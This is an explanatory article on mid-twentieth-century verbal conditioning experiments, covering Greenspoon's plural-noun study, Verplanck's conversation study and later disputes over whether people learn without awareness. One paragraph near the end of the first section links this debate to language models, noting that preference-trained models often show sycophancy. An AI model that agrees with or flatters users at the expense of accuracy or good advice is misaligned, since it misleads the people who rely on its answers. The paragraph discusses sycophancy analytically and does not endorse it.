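# Verbal conditioning of agreement in humans without awareness

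## What was claimed, and what "agreement" and "awareness" mean

Verbal conditioning is a change in what a person says, caused by a listener responding to some of it and not the rest. Psychologists have studied it since about 1950. In the experiment that started the argument, Joel Greenspoon, then a graduate student at Indiana University, had students say aloud whatever words came to mind, one at a time. Each session lasted fifty minutes, according to EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning*. The experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun, and plural nouns became more frequent. Greenspoon also claimed that the speakers could report neither the murmur nor the change in their own speech, according to Wilson and Verplanck's summary in *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* (1956).

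If that is right, small signs of approval can influence what people say, even when they would sincerely deny being influenced. Critics replied that the speakers who changed had worked out what the experimenter wanted. Understanding the dispute requires some terms from animal experiments and some care with the words "agreement" and "unaware", which both sides used loosely.

### Operant conditioning

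Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's own behaviour. For example, an experimenter puts a hungry pigeon in a box, draws a line on the wall a little above the bird's usual head height, and counts how often its head crosses the line. The experimenter then opens a food tray for a moment after every crossing. Within a couple of minutes, the bird is holding its head above the line nearly all the time.

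The food here is the reinforcer, an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. The rule that food follows every crossing of the line is the contingency. The baseline rate (older papers call it the operant level) is the frequency of crossings before any food arrived, and it is needed to tell whether anything changed. If the experimenter stops opening the tray, crossings become rarer again, which psychologists call extinction. When a behaviour increases with the reinforcer and decreases once it is withdrawn, the change is hard to attribute to boredom or the passing of time.

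The procedure needs little change to work with people. Verplanck's *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior* (1956) gives instructions for getting a student to tap their chin with their forefinger. The experimenter tells the student only that the job is to earn points and that each tap of the pencil on the table means a point. The experimenter first taps for any movement, then only for hand movements, then only for movements towards the chin. Some people made the chosen movement at a high, steady rate after a single reinforcement, but could not necessarily say what was earning them points.

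Reinforcement cannot change a response that has already happened, so a contingency always covers a class of responses. In these experiments, the response class is the set of utterances that the experimenter reinforces. Greenspoon reinforced plural nouns, a class that includes "teeth", "ships" and "quarrels", which share little except their grammar. The class must have a baseline rate above zero, or there is nothing to reinforce. Wilson and Verplanck tried adverbs, and nine of their 16 speakers never produced one. Speakers may also settle on a different class from the one the experimenter has in mind. When Wilson and Verplanck had experimenters reinforce any word related to travel, some speakers settled on place names and others on means of transport.

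Whether an event is a reinforcer depends on its effect, which an experimenter can discover only by trying it. A smile or a "good" works from some people and not from others. One year Verplanck's introductory laboratory class tried to reproduce Greenspoon's result, and most of the students failed with everyone they tested. The few who succeeded seemed to Verplanck to be the best-looking and most mature, the ones with some prestige, which suggested that the murmur worked when the speaker cared about the person murmuring. The class's failures seem at odds with the 1956 experiments, in which plural nouns increased in 13 of 14 speakers. Wilson and Verplanck called that effect easy to reproduce.

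Much of this vocabulary comes from B. F. Skinner, who worked with rats and pigeons and later argued that speech, like other behaviour, is controlled by its consequences, which for speech are mostly what listeners do. The linguist Noam Chomsky, in a famously hostile review, *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), described the goal as predicting and controlling speech "by observing and manipulating the physical environment of the speaker". Skinner's book came out only in 1957, but earlier versions had circulated for years. His argument was about speech but his data came from animals, so experiments were still needed to find out whether a listener's murmur affects a talker the way food affects a pigeon.

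Greenspoon was well placed to try, since Skinner chaired the psychology department at Indiana. He had a second motive, according to behavioranalysishistory's *Greenspoon, Joel*. Carl Rogers's "non-directive" therapy was then popular. Its practitioners aimed to let the client direct the conversation, and they often said "um-hmm". Greenspoon argued that "um-hmm" was a reinforcer, which would mean the therapists were directing their clients.

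### Two senses of "agreement"

"Conditioning of agreement" can mean two things. In most of the experiments, the listener agreed in order to reinforce some other behavior by the speaker. The clearest case is Verplanck's *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955). Students chatted with friends and roommates and counted the sentences that began "I think", "I believe" or the like. For part of the time they answered each of these sentences with "You're right" or a nod, and the speakers then gave more opinions.

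In those conversations, the experimenter agreed with whatever opinions the speaker offered. Marxism was among the topics, and a speaker who detested it would have received the same nod as one who admired it. Speakers were therefore rewarded for stating opinions, not for agreeing with anyone, and they came to state opinions more often.

A few experimenters reinforced the speaker's own agreement. In these experiments, an interviewer presents statements of opinion to someone and says "good" each time the person endorses one. The response class is agreement itself, so an increase means the person has become more likely to agree. Only this kind of experiment directly matches the behavior of a yes-man, someone who agrees because agreement is well received. The studies that reinforced plural nouns or opinions in general provide indirect evidence. They can show that approval changes speech and how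 much the speaker notices, but not whether approval makes people more likely to agree.

### Five things a person may be unaware of

Later writers do not even agree on what Greenspoon's speakers were unaware of. For Wilson and Verplanck it was the murmur and the change in their speech. Hineline (2013), in *The Evolving Behaviorist/Mentalist Disagreements*, has most of them unable to describe the relation between the two, which is a different failing. Someone in one of these experiments may be ignorant of at least five things:

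- Being in an experiment. Verplanck's speakers took the half-hour for an ordinary chat.
- The reinforcer. A speaker never notices that the experimenter has been murmuring.
- The contingency. A speaker hears "good" every so often and cannot say which words bring it on.
- The change in their own speech. A speaker doubles their output of plural nouns and believes the words came out at random.
- Their motive for changing. A speaker gives more opinions because a friend keeps agreeing, and puts it down to the topic being interesting.

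A person can know one of these without knowing another. Everyone in Wilson and Verplanck's experiments was told that the task was a study of vocabulary, so they knew they were in a study, but nobody called it a conditioning experiment. Twelve of the 14 speakers questioned after the first experiment mentioned the reinforcer, which was a murmured "mmm-hmm" or "good", or the sight of the experimenter writing the word down. Only six of them could name the response class. One speaker noticed the writing, thought it was a bad sign, and produced more of the reinforced words anyway.

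Verplanck reports an odder case from personal experience. After Verplanck described the conversation experiment to an acquaintance, the acquaintance tried it on Verplanck, who showed the effect without suspecting anything. Verplanck knew the contingency as well as almost anyone, but did not know it was in force.

A speaker can also notice the change and dislike it. In one point-earning session, the experimenter was reinforcing any mention of close relatives. The speaker suddenly said, "You've got me talking about my family, and it's none of your business", sat silent for a while and moved on to other subjects. It later emerged that the speaker had been worrying about an alcoholic brother.

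Most of the dispute concerns the contingency, so "awareness" is best used only for contingency awareness, meaning a person's ability to report the contingency or a rule close enough to it to earn reinforcers. Including these approximate rules makes a large difference to how many people count as aware. In the experiment with travel words, where other speakers earned a "good" for words about living things, 13 of 15 people reported the reinforcer. Three of the 13 named the response class correctly, and another five named part of it or something that overlapped with it, such as "biological terms" for living things. The number of aware people among the 13 is therefore three under strict scoring, or eight if partial and overlapping answers count.

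There is a good reason to score awareness leniently. A speaker in Greenspoon's experiment might decide that the experimenter likes kitchen equipment, and say "forks, plates, saucepans". The guess is wrong, but it produces plural nouns, so the experimenter keeps murmuring in response. Psychologists call such a guess a correlated hypothesis. A speaker who holds one will fail a strict test of awareness despite acting on a theory about what the experimenter wants.

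### Two rival accounts

Automatic strengthening is the view that a reinforcer directly raises the frequency of a response, without the person having to understand anything. If this view is right, speakers who cannot report the contingency should still increase that response, perhaps as much as those who can. Some speakers would also learn to state the rule, but this would be incidental to the change.

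On the hypothesis account, people change what they say because they guess what is wanted and choose to comply. Speakers without a useful guess should therefore stay near their baseline rate, while those who form one should start to change at about that moment, and only if they want to comply. The speaker who objected to talking about family fits this account rather well, since noticing what was going on reduced the behaviour.

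Wilson and Verplanck's results give some support to each side. They saw no striking difference in behaviour between speakers who became aware and those who did not, which is what one would expect if the strengthening were automatic. But they also thought the speakers seemed to be following instructions they had given themselves, and quote one as saying "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them". The experiments could not settle which description was true of most people, because there were so few speakers and they were asked only one open question, at the end of the session.

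The argument then went on for two decades, partly because the disputants kept changing what people were supposed to be aware of. In *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962), Verplanck complained that the debate had been reduced to "You can't" and "I can", with nobody keeping to one account of what could or could not happen. Verplanck held that only the rise and fall of the behaviour shows conditioning, whatever the person says about it. That is a fair test of conditioning, but the claim that people learn *without awareness* is about what they know, so an experimenter needs some evidence of what they know to test it.

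Hineline, a behaviour analyst who takes the behaviourist side, makes a related complaint about critics who argued that participants at least know they are in an experiment, and that this knowledge is essential to the effect even where it does not match the contingency. By 1975 one of these critics, William Brewer, denied there was convincing evidence of any conditioning in adult humans. Hineline objects that the critics' argument obliges behaviourists to prove that participants had no awareness of any kind, which nobody could do. His objection is a good one against so loose a standard, but it is weaker against the correlated hypothesis, which is a specific guess that an experimenter can ask about and score.

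Hineline has another answer to that. A rat that gets food only for lever presses at least 20 seconds apart will also make many presses after 16 to 19 seconds, and these persist even though they never earn food. Hineline suggests that people's guesses may persist in the same way, alongside the learning but without contributing to it. This is possible, but the rat example doesn't show it. Testing it would require changing what people believe while keeping the contingency the same, and seeing whether their speech changes with their beliefs.

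There is some evidence that people's behaviour does not always follow the rule they state. Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp had students sort picture cards into two piles, stating the rule they were following before they placed each card. For one group, the experimenter said "Right" based only on the stated rule, regardless of where the student put the card. After the experimenter began calling some correct statements "Wrong", these students still stated the correct rule on 92% of trials but put the card in the correct pile on only 77%. Verplanck concluded that people do not always carry out their intentions. He may be right, but this group was not rewarded for correct placements, and a student who hears "Wrong" after stating a correct rule might sensibly try the other pile.

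In a second group, "Right" depended on where the student placed the card. These students placed 72% of cards correctly but stated a workable rule on only 48% of trials. Verplanck took the gap to mean that they were sorting better than their rules could explain. But because random sorting gets half the cards right, students who followed a workable rule whenever they had one and guessed otherwise would have scored about 74%.

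The same question now arises about language models. Most go through preference training, which adjusts them to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate more highly. Many show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If approval can produce agreement in people who have no idea what is wanted of them, then agreement in a model is weak evidence of any intention to please. But if people must first guess what is wanted and decide to act on that guess, calling a model a yes-man implies that something in the model plays the part of that guess and decision.

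## Experiments with single words and sentences

Greenspoon (1955), *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds*, is the full report of an experiment first described in a short notice five years earlier. The experiment tested two sounds and two classes of response, though it is famous for only one of each. The sounds were an approving "mmm-hmm" and a disapproving "huh-uh", and the response classes were plural nouns and all other responses. Students in each experimental group heard one of the sounds after every response in one of the classes, while a control group heard neither sound.

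The 75 students in Greenspoon's experiment came from introductory psychology and speech classes. In *Yoked Control Versus Random Reinforcement*, Hoover and Deitchman (1972) quote the instructions, which ruled out sentences, phrases and counting and gave no hint that Greenspoon favored some words over others.

Maxwell (1970), in *The Effects of Degree of Structure of Paradigm and Reinforcement on Awareness*, gives the four results:

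| Sound | After plural nouns | After all other words |
|---|---|---|
| "Mmm-hmm" | Plural nouns increased | Other words increased |
| "Huh-uh" | Plural nouns decreased | Other words increased |

Surprisingly, "huh-uh" increased the other words. Students who took the sound to mean "no" and knew what triggered it should have said fewer of them, so these students probably hadn't worked out the contingency. But the result is also hard to explain as automatic strengthening, because the same sound weakened one kind of word and strengthened another. Greenspoon concluded that whether a sound reinforces depends partly on the response it follows.

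Alternatively, any noise from a listener may keep a person talking, and someone who talks more will say more words that are not plural nouns, since most words aren't. Salzinger (2008), in *Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, describes something similar in interviews. When Salzinger's group reinforced only statements about the speaker's own feelings, speech in general changed first, then statements about the speaker, and only then statements about feelings. If the sounds here simply made people talk more, the results for "other words" are weak evidence that anyone learned a contingency. The results for plural nouns are better evidence, because the two sounds had opposite effects on how many people said.

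After a stretch with no sounds, Greenspoon asked each student four questions. Ten could describe the relation between their words and the sounds, and Greenspoon left their data out of the analysis. This is a reasonable way to test whether the effect occurs in people who are unaware, but identifying those people depends entirely on the four questions. A student who had a useful guess but didn't mention it would have stayed in the analysis. Ten out of 75 also makes awareness look rarer than it was, since the control group heard no sounds and had no relation to report.

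### Choosing a pronoun

Experiments in which people speak freely are slow to run and score. Salzinger recalls that excitement over Greenspoon's result led to a surge of studies that were more mechanical and took less time. Many of them were based on a task that Charles Taffel had also published in 1955.

Maxwell describes how Taffel gave 90 psychiatric patients a series of 80 cards, each with a verb and six personal pronouns on it. For each card, the patient made up a sentence that used the verb and began with one of the pronouns. For one group, Taffel said "good" whenever the sentence began with "I" or "we". Another group saw a light flash after those sentences, and the rest got no response. "Good" increased the use of "I" and "we", but the light did not. After a short interview, Taffel judged that none of the patients knew the contingency or the purpose of the experiment.

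That is surprising, because Taffel's contingency is much easier to spot than Greenspoon's. A person saying words freely can vary their topic, length, sound and grammar, and the experimenter might be rewarding any of these. On Taffel's cards, the only obvious choice is the pronoun. Someone choosing at random would hear "good" on about a third of the 80 cards, or about 27 times, and could test a guess by starting the next sentence with "I". Dixon (1966) adds in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* that the pause between cards gives people time to think about the contingency.

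Salzinger, a behaviour analyst unwilling to give ground to the critics, thinks many of these pronoun experiments didn't show conditioning. In his view, people noticed within a few trials which pronoun earned a "right", told themselves to use it, and did so enthusiastically. This is roughly the hypothesis account, though Salzinger accepts it only for the simple tasks. Later experimenters who questioned people at greater length about this kind of task found that far more were aware, so Taffel probably found none because his interview was short.

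The choice of reinforcer also mattered. Maxwell reports that Buss, Gerjuoy and Zusman ran a similar task with students and psychiatric patients and found that "good" worked, as did cigarettes or candy, but poker chips that could be exchanged for cigarettes or candy did not. People deliberately working for a reward should have valued the chips nearly as much as the things they could be exchanged for, so the result doesn't fit a simple account in which people calculate what they will get. It also doesn't show that "good" worked without people understanding it.

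If awareness depends on how obvious the contingency is, changing the words on the cards should change how many people become aware. Frederick Kanfer and John McBrearty tested this in 1961. Their cards offered a hostile word and a neutral one, and they said "good" when the person built a sentence around the hostile word. Some people saw intense hostile words, and others saw mild ones that were harder to tell from the neutral words. Maxwell reports that more people became aware with the intense words. Aware people in both groups changed what they said, but among the unaware, only those with the mild words did.

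Kanfer and McBrearty inferred that making the words easier to tell apart affects learning and reports of awareness differently. Their result suggests that some people learned a subtle contingency without being able to report it. But the "unaware" people given the mild words may simply have been trying harder than the other unaware people. When the contingency is obvious, anyone paying attention will probably notice it, so those counted as unaware are mainly inattentive. When it is subtle, attentive people can miss it too, or sense it vaguely without managing to put it into words.

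### The effect repeated

Wilson and Verplanck returned to free speech, and their results made the effect look more solid but the claim that it happens without awareness look weaker. In *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, 15 psychology students ran the sessions on fellow students, mostly in the speakers' own rooms. Each speaker was to say 800 words. The experimenter reinforced nothing for the first 100, reinforced either plural nouns or adverbs for the next 300, stopped for 100, and then reinforced the other class for the last 300. Half the experimenters reinforced a word by saying "mmm-hmm" or "good", and the other half by visibly writing it down.

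This design compares each speaker with their own baseline rate. Thirteen of the 14 speakers used more plural nouns when reinforced, with a median increase of 95% among those 13. A rise this consistent would occur by chance in about two of every thousand experiments. Plural nouns increased in six of the seven speakers reinforced by writing the word down and in all seven reinforced by spoken sounds. The total rate of talking did not differ significantly between the reinforced and unreinforced stretches, so the extra plural nouns did not come from people talking more.

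Individual increases ranged from 6% to 2,800%. The largest are less impressive than they sound because the starting rates could be very low. A person who says one plural noun in the first 100 words and then ten in every 100 has increased by 900%. The number of people whose rate rose is a better guide to whether the effect is real.

When the experimenters stopped reinforcing plural nouns, the rate fell in eight of the 11 speakers with figures, which could easily be chance. Wilson and Verplanck thought 100 words was too short for extinction, so they allowed 200 in their second experiment, which used words about travel or living things. Speakers had said the reinforced words more often in 14 of 16 cases, and during extinction 13 of them said those words less often, by a median of 45%. While the experimenter reinforced one topic, words on the other did not change significantly. The change therefore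 followed the reinforcement, and it is hard to explain by people warming up or getting bored.

The answers about awareness are less favourable to Greenspoon. Most speakers in the first experiment had noticed the reinforcer. Six named the response class, and two more named part of it or something related. One speaker told the experimenter that "for a while you liked nouns, and then you didn't care what I said", which described the sequence of the experiment correctly but got the class slightly wrong. On a lenient count, eight of the 14 were aware, and the single open question they were asked may well have missed others.

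But only one of the 14 speakers failed to produce more plural nouns, so at least five of the remaining six must have done so without naming the class even roughly. They may have had a guess and kept it to themselves, they may have forgotten it by the end, or they may have learned without one.

Other experimenters reported much less awareness than this. Maxwell summarises a 1958 review of the field by Leonard Krasner, who combined 31 studies to see how many participants had become aware. More than half of the studies reported that none had. The participants were mostly psychology students or hospital patients with schizophrenia, and sessions lasted from ten to fifty minutes.

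Krasner's count is weaker evidence than it looks, because each experimenter decided what counted as awareness. An experimenter who accepts only the words "plural nouns" will find fewer aware people than one who accepts "nouns", even if the participants give identical answers. Most of the studies also relied on a single experimenter. Verplanck's laboratory class had few successes and many failures, which showed how much the results can depend on the experimenter. In *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior*, Verplanck warned that many people will not become conditioned if the instructions give them no reason to respond to the murmur.

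### When "mmm-hmm" sounds like criticism

One reason for such failures is that people don't all hear the murmur as approval. Mandler and Kaplan found this in 1956, when they repeated Greenspoon's procedure with almost the same instructions. According to Maxwell, "mmm-hmm" had little effect on plural nouns overall. When asked about the sound, some speakers said they had thought it meant they were saying the right kind of word, while others had thought it meant they were going wrong. The first group had produced more plural nouns, and the second had produced fewer.

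So the sound had influenced both groups, but in opposite directions, which the average did not show. This is a difficulty for any version of automatic strengthening in which the sound has its effect regardless of how the person interprets it. A behaviourist can reply that "mmm-hmm" reinforces some people and not others, depending on their history with such sounds, and that the interview only showed which were which. This is consistent with everything Mandler and Kaplan found, but a behaviourist who accepts it can no longer claim that a person's interpretation of the sound is irrelevant.

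On the other hand, none of the speakers could state the contingency. Most had a wrong theory of how their words were related to the experimenter's behaviour. The people who took the murmur as criticism therefore cut down on plural nouns without being able to say that they were doing so. They may have been acting on correlated hypotheses, for instance by dropping a topic that happened to be full of plurals. If they weren't, Mandler and Kaplan had found people who understood the murmur as criticism without knowing which words prompted it.

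People were grouped after the session, according to what they remembered thinking. The idea also doesn't hold for everyone, since the speaker in Wilson and Verplanck's experiment who thought that having a word written down was a bad sign went on to say more of those words. An experimenter could test the idea better by telling people beforehand what the sound means.

### Was Greenspoon's effect there at all?

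By 1962 some critics doubted that Greenspoon had found an effect. Charles Spielberger and Douglas DeNike reexamined his figures and noticed that the average number of plural nouns fell during the session in both the reinforced and control groups. The reinforced group said more plural nouns overall, but Greenspoon had not shown that the gap between the groups grew.

As Maxwell explains, Greenspoon reported only the overall difference between the reinforced and control students. Suppose the reinforced students say 30 plural nouns in the first ten minutes and 20 in the last ten, while the control students go from 20 to 10. The reinforced students say more plural nouns over the whole session, but they were ten ahead at both the start and the end, so they may just have been people who use more plural nouns. To rule that out, an experimenter has to show that the two groups changed differently over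 time, which statisticians call an interaction between group and time.

This criticism is sound, but it doesn't prove that the murmur had no effect. People saying words for fifty minutes may run out of obvious ones, so the total could decline even if the murmur kept some words coming. The lack of a widening gap is a more serious problem, but if the murmur had its full effect within the first few words, the gap would open almost at once and then stay the same. This isn't far-fetched, since Verplanck saw movements reach their full rate after a single reinforcement. The criticism also applies only to comparisons between groups of different people. Wilson and Verplanck had compared each speaker with that speaker's own first 100 words, so unequal groups cannot explain their result.

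Spielberger and DeNike also repeated the experiment, with 32 male psychology students. They followed Greenspoon's procedure closely, except that they matched the reinforced and control students for baseline rate. Every reinforced student noticed the murmur, but none could state the contingency. Some had formed partly correct hypotheses. After Spielberger and DeNike excluded these students from the analysis, the remaining reinforced students did not use significantly more plural nouns than the control group.

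With 32 students in two groups, and some of the reinforced ones excluded, a modest effect would have been hard to detect. The choice of whom to exclude also matters a good deal. Dixon mentions a 1961 experiment by Crowne and colleagues that used Greenspoon's technique and a five-question interview. They excluded the people who reported the correct contingency, and the others still showed a significant effect. Spielberger and DeNike also excluded people with partly correct guesses, and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if most of the effect comes from people whose wrong guesses still lead them to give the reinforced response.

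Greenspoon responded to those guesses in 1963. Dixon quotes his central point, which uses the behaviourist idea of a discriminative stimulus, a cue in whose presence a response has earned reinforcement before, such as a light that is on whenever pecking produces food. Greenspoon suggested that a speaker's own words can be such cues. A student says "forks" and hears a murmur, and "forks" then makes "plates" more likely, without any plan. When the experimenter later asks what was going on, the student looks back over the list and says it was kitchen equipment. The "hypothesis" would then be a description of what the student had done rather than its cause.

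Dixon thinks this may be the simpler explanation, and adds that the questioning itself may prompt people to review what they said. This explanation also accounts for why the people who had a guess were the ones who changed, since the others would have no pattern to look back on. Interviewing people at the end of a session can't refute it.

But if people put their answers together afterwards, that also weakens Greenspoon's own case, because he relied on such answers to decide which students were unaware. Someone who says "I have no idea" may have had a good idea of what was going on half an hour earlier. To settle the matter, experimenters would have to find out what people were thinking during the session.

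### What the speakers had learned

These experiments assume that people learn the class of words the experimenter has in mind. Matarazzo, Saslow and Pareis compared two classes in 1960, with 80 people aged 18 to 47. They said "good" to some people after plural nouns and to others after words that clearly named a person. In Maxwell's account, words for people increased easily and plural nouns did not.

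This was unexpected, because all seven of the plural-noun studies that Krasner had reviewed were successful. Matarazzo and his colleagues wondered whether "good" was the reason, since earlier experimenters had mostly used other signals. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because some of Wilson and Verplanck's experimenters had said "good" and plural nouns still increased. Their more interesting suggestion was that it is easier to see what "mother, neighbor, friend, architect, plumber" have in common than "books, apples, cars, shoes, flowers". They cited Skinner's remark that one might well discover that a listener is interested in people, but would rarely discover an interest in plurals.

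What people said about the experiment partly supports this. Matarazzo and his colleagues asked them what they thought its purpose was, and why. Those who increased their use of words for people were also better able to say what the experimenter's "good" was for, as we would expect if the learning depends on having the idea. But a class that is easy to name could also be easier to strengthen automatically. "Mother" brings "father" to mind even when the speaker isn't trying to please the experimenter, whereas "books" doesn't particularly bring "shoes" to mind.

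Salzinger's group found that speakers could also learn a narrower class than the one intended. In 1963 they repeated Greenspoon's experiment with people speaking in sentences, and reinforced plural nouns. Salzinger reports that the increase was in plural nouns ending in an "s" or "z" sound. Most English plurals end that way, but "teeth" and "children" don't. Salzinger concludes that the class people learn depends partly on how strong it was before the experiment.

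That makes the usual test of awareness seem rather crude. If a speaker has learned to produce words with a certain ending, "plural nouns" doesn't accurately describe what they learned, so their failure to say it is weak evidence that they were unaware. The finding is also hard to reconcile with some of the guesses that the hypothesis account relies on. A speaker who had decided to say plurals would include "children", and one who was listing members of a family would have no reason to prefer words ending in "s". Dixon suggests that learning might happen without any guess, because words with the same ending share a movement of the lips and tongue, which reinforcement might strengthen. But a speaker might also notice that the experimenter liked words ending in "s".

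Hoover and Deitchman murmured "mmm-hmm" after words that began with a vowel. A wrong guess is even less likely to help with this class, because kitchen equipment, cities and relatives would each supply a few such words, but no ordinary topic consists mainly of them. Hoover and Deitchman also controlled for the possibility that murmuring simply encourages people. Each speaker in one control group heard "mmm-hmm" at the same points in the word sequence as a partner in the vowel group, whatever the word was. Speakers in another control group heard the same number of murmurs at random points. Hoover and Deitchman excluded anyone who could state the contingency.

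In the last 15 words, after the murmurs stopped, the vowel group produced a median of 2.5 words beginning with a vowel, compared with about 1.2 in each control group. The difference was barely statistically significant and amounts to little more than one word per person. Each group had four women.

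## Experiments in ordinary conversation and therapy

For his 1955 experiment, Verplanck used real conversations, mostly in student rooms, with people who did not know that an experiment was going on. He chose this setting because friends who are chatting have less reason to wonder what a listener's murmur means than someone who says words one at a time to an experimenter. Psychologists often cited the result as evidence that a listener's agreement changes what people say in everyday life, but other behaviourists soon doubted the data.

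### Verplanck's conversations

Seventeen students from Verplanck's course on learning acted as experimenters. The 24 speakers were mostly their friends and roommates, but included one uncle and one stranger. The conversations covered whatever came up, including holidays, architecture and the pianist Liberace. Each experimenter needed a clock, something to write on and half an hour alone with the speaker, divided into three ten-minute periods.

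Sessions usually began with a period for measuring the speaker's baseline rate of giving opinions. The experimenter tallied every statement, using a different mark for opinions, and disguised the marks as doodles. A statement counted as an opinion only if it began with "I think" or a similar set phrase. The experimenter kept quiet except to ask "What did you say?" if the conversation slowed.

For the next ten minutes, the experimenters responded to every opinion. Some agreed, nodding and smiling if they had no chance to speak. Others paraphrased the opinion. In the last ten minutes, they tried to produce extinction, either by disagreeing with each opinion or by not responding. They never added anything new to the conversation.

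Seventeen speakers went through the periods in this order. For the other seven, the experimenter agreed with opinions in the first and last periods and stayed silent in the middle one, to check whether people simply give more opinions after ten minutes of conversation. The table gives the median share of statements that were opinions.

| Speakers | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
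| 17 in the usual order | 0.32 (baseline) | 0.56 (agreement or paraphrase) | 0.33 (disagreement or silence) |
| 7 in the reversed order | 0.57 (agreement) | 0.30 (silence) | 0.60 (agreement) |

All 24 speakers gave a larger share of opinions when the experimenter reinforced opinions than in the period before. If the experimenter's responses had made no difference, the odds against this would be about 17 million to one. When the reinforcement stopped, the share fell for 21 of the 24. People did not talk significantly more or less in any period, so opinions replaced other remarks. A speaker with the median figures in the usual order would have given about 17 opinions in the first ten minutes, 32 in the next ten and 17 in the last.

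These figures measure how often people gave opinions, not which ones they held, and even the number of opinions may not have changed. "Liberace is dreadful" would not have counted as an opinion, but "I think I left my coat at the restaurant" would have. A speaker could have produced the same result by putting "I think" in front of more remarks, without expressing any more opinions. Speakers in Salzinger's plural-noun experiment had also learned something narrower than the class the experimenters had in mind.

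The fall at the end also has a more ordinary explanation in some cases. Verplanck noticed that some speakers responded to disagreement by citing facts to support their case. People don't usually introduce a fact with "I think", so this would itself lower the share of opinions. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in the reversed-order group the experimenters never disagreed with anyone, and the median share still fell by nearly half when they went silent.

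Verplanck reported that no speaker showed any sign of knowing about the experiment or the manipulation. But he had told the experimenters to abandon the experiment if the speaker seemed suspicious, which they did in a few cases, so the completed sessions excluded those speakers. The speakers did notice that something was different about their friends. Some became angry at the disagreement or remarked on the friend's lack of interest, and one person in the reversed-order group gave the experimenter "queer, searching glances" when the agreement started again.

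The experiment is good evidence that the speakers did not know they were in a study, but nobody interviewed them about the contingency, so it leaves open whether they were aware of it. A speaker could easily have thought "she seems interested in what I think" and continued in the same way. People often have such thoughts in conversation without suspecting an experiment, and this one is close enough to the contingency that acting on it would bring plenty of agreement.

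### Could the students' records be trusted?

The student who did the reinforcing in each conversation also did the counting, knew the expected result, and was taking a course from the man who had predicted it. All 17 students got that result, whereas most of the students in Verplanck's introductory laboratory class had failed when they used Greenspoon's "mmm-hmm". The conversation experimenters were more experienced, having already conditioned rats to press bars and people to tap their chins, and "You're right" from a friend may work better than "mmm-hmm". Even so, a 100% success rate is unusual in this literature.

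Verplanck anticipated the objection that the students had made up their data. He rejected it "without hesitation", because of their earlier work and because the data were consistent with one another. He also anticipated the objection that the students had heard more opinions when they expected more, but doubted it because some of them had been openly sceptical about the experiment beforehand. He added that anyone could check both points by repeating the experiment with a tape recorder, which only one of his students had managed to use.

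His answer about invented data is weak, because students who all know the predicted result can invent figures that agree closely, perhaps more closely than real figures would.

His answer about biased counting is somewhat better. The students certainly differed in what they counted as a statement. When the same student ran two conversations, the two speakers' rates of talking tended to be similar (a correlation of 0.65), which Verplanck attributed partly to the student's way of counting. Such errors can also favour the expected result. *People studying people* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1997) describes a check for recording errors in a small, non-random set of experiments, where the errors favoured the researchers' hypotheses more often than chance would explain.

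But a student would have had to misclassify about 14 statements in ten minutes to record a share of 0.56 when the true share was 0.32. That seems like too many for honest mistakes, since the student only had to listen for a few set phrases. If the effect was not real, biased hearing probably doesn't explain all of the recorded increase, which makes the charge that students invented data more important.

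Nathan Azrin, William Holz, Roger Ulrich and Israel Goldiamond took up that charge in 1961, in a paper with almost the same title as Verplanck's. They did not oppose conditioning, and they published in the behaviourists' own *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*. They first tried to repeat the procedure closely, with 19 student experimenters. Only two managed to follow it, and there was evidence that some of the others had invented part or all of their data.

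Azrin and his colleagues then tried four experienced experimenters, but none of them could complete the experiment. When the experimenters did not react to what their speakers said, all 12 speakers left the room within ten minutes.

Verplanck had seen something similar in his final periods, when seven speakers fell silent or left before the ten minutes were up. It is harder to understand how 17 of his speakers got through the *first* ten minutes, when the experimenter was supposed to say almost nothing. Verplanck reported that the experimenters needed few prompting questions. Friends may put up with a dull listener for longer than other people would, and many of the speakers were in their own rooms, so they may have had nowhere else to go. His students may also have broken the rules a little to keep the conversation going, and not thought it worth mentioning. Three of the 20 students in the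 class had told him they couldn't do the experiment, and another could do it only by telephone.

Ulrich made a larger attempt in 1962, with 151 student experimenters. About one in five followed the procedure to the end, and their sessions showed no significant conditioning or extinction. These results are stronger evidence against Verplanck's finding than the reports of cheating are. An experiment that is hard to carry out may still have found a real effect, but about 30 completed sessions should have been plenty to detect an effect that Verplanck had found in all 24 people tested.

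This shows that students given this assignment sometimes invent results, though it doesn't prove that Verplanck's students did. Survey interviewers sometimes cheat in this way too. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe a study by Herbert Hyman and colleagues, who sent 15 interviewers to question people without telling them that some were actors. One actor played a hostile bigot who tried to avoid answering, and four of the interviewers made up a great deal of what they reported about him. The interviewers also cheated, though less, with a cooperative liberal who endlessly qualified every answer. People seem to fabricate more when doing the job honestly is unpleasant, as it is when you have to sit in silence while a friend tries to talk to you.

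### A confederate in the waiting room

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by having one prepared person do the job and behave normally during the baseline period. Richard Centers did this in 1963, in an experiment that Hineline describes. Participants sat in what they thought was a laboratory waiting room and talked to someone secretly working for the experimenter. In the first phase, this confederate paid general, noncommittal attention to everything they said, which gave a baseline rate without the strange silences.

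Centers studied three kinds of remark: opinions, information and questions. In the second phase, the confederate responded to these by nodding, agreeing or restating what the person had said, and varied the response to sound natural. In the last ten minutes, the confederate disagreed, disapproved or did not respond. Opinions and information changed as expected, but questions showed no systematic effect.

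Agreement may have failed to increase the number of questions because it doesn't answer them. A nod doesn't help someone who has asked what time the experiment starts. Both sides in the dispute could accept this explanation. A behaviourist would say that answers reinforce questions. A supporter of the hypothesis account would say that a person whose questions keep getting nods has no reason to think that more questions are wanted.

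Hineline values experiments like this because the participants were unaware of the contingency and had no sense that anyone was asking anything of them. This is a good reply to critics who said that people in conditioning experiments respond because they know they are in one. The waiting room setting also weakens the influence of demand characteristics (cues to what an experimenter hopes to find), since the participants thought the experiment had not started.

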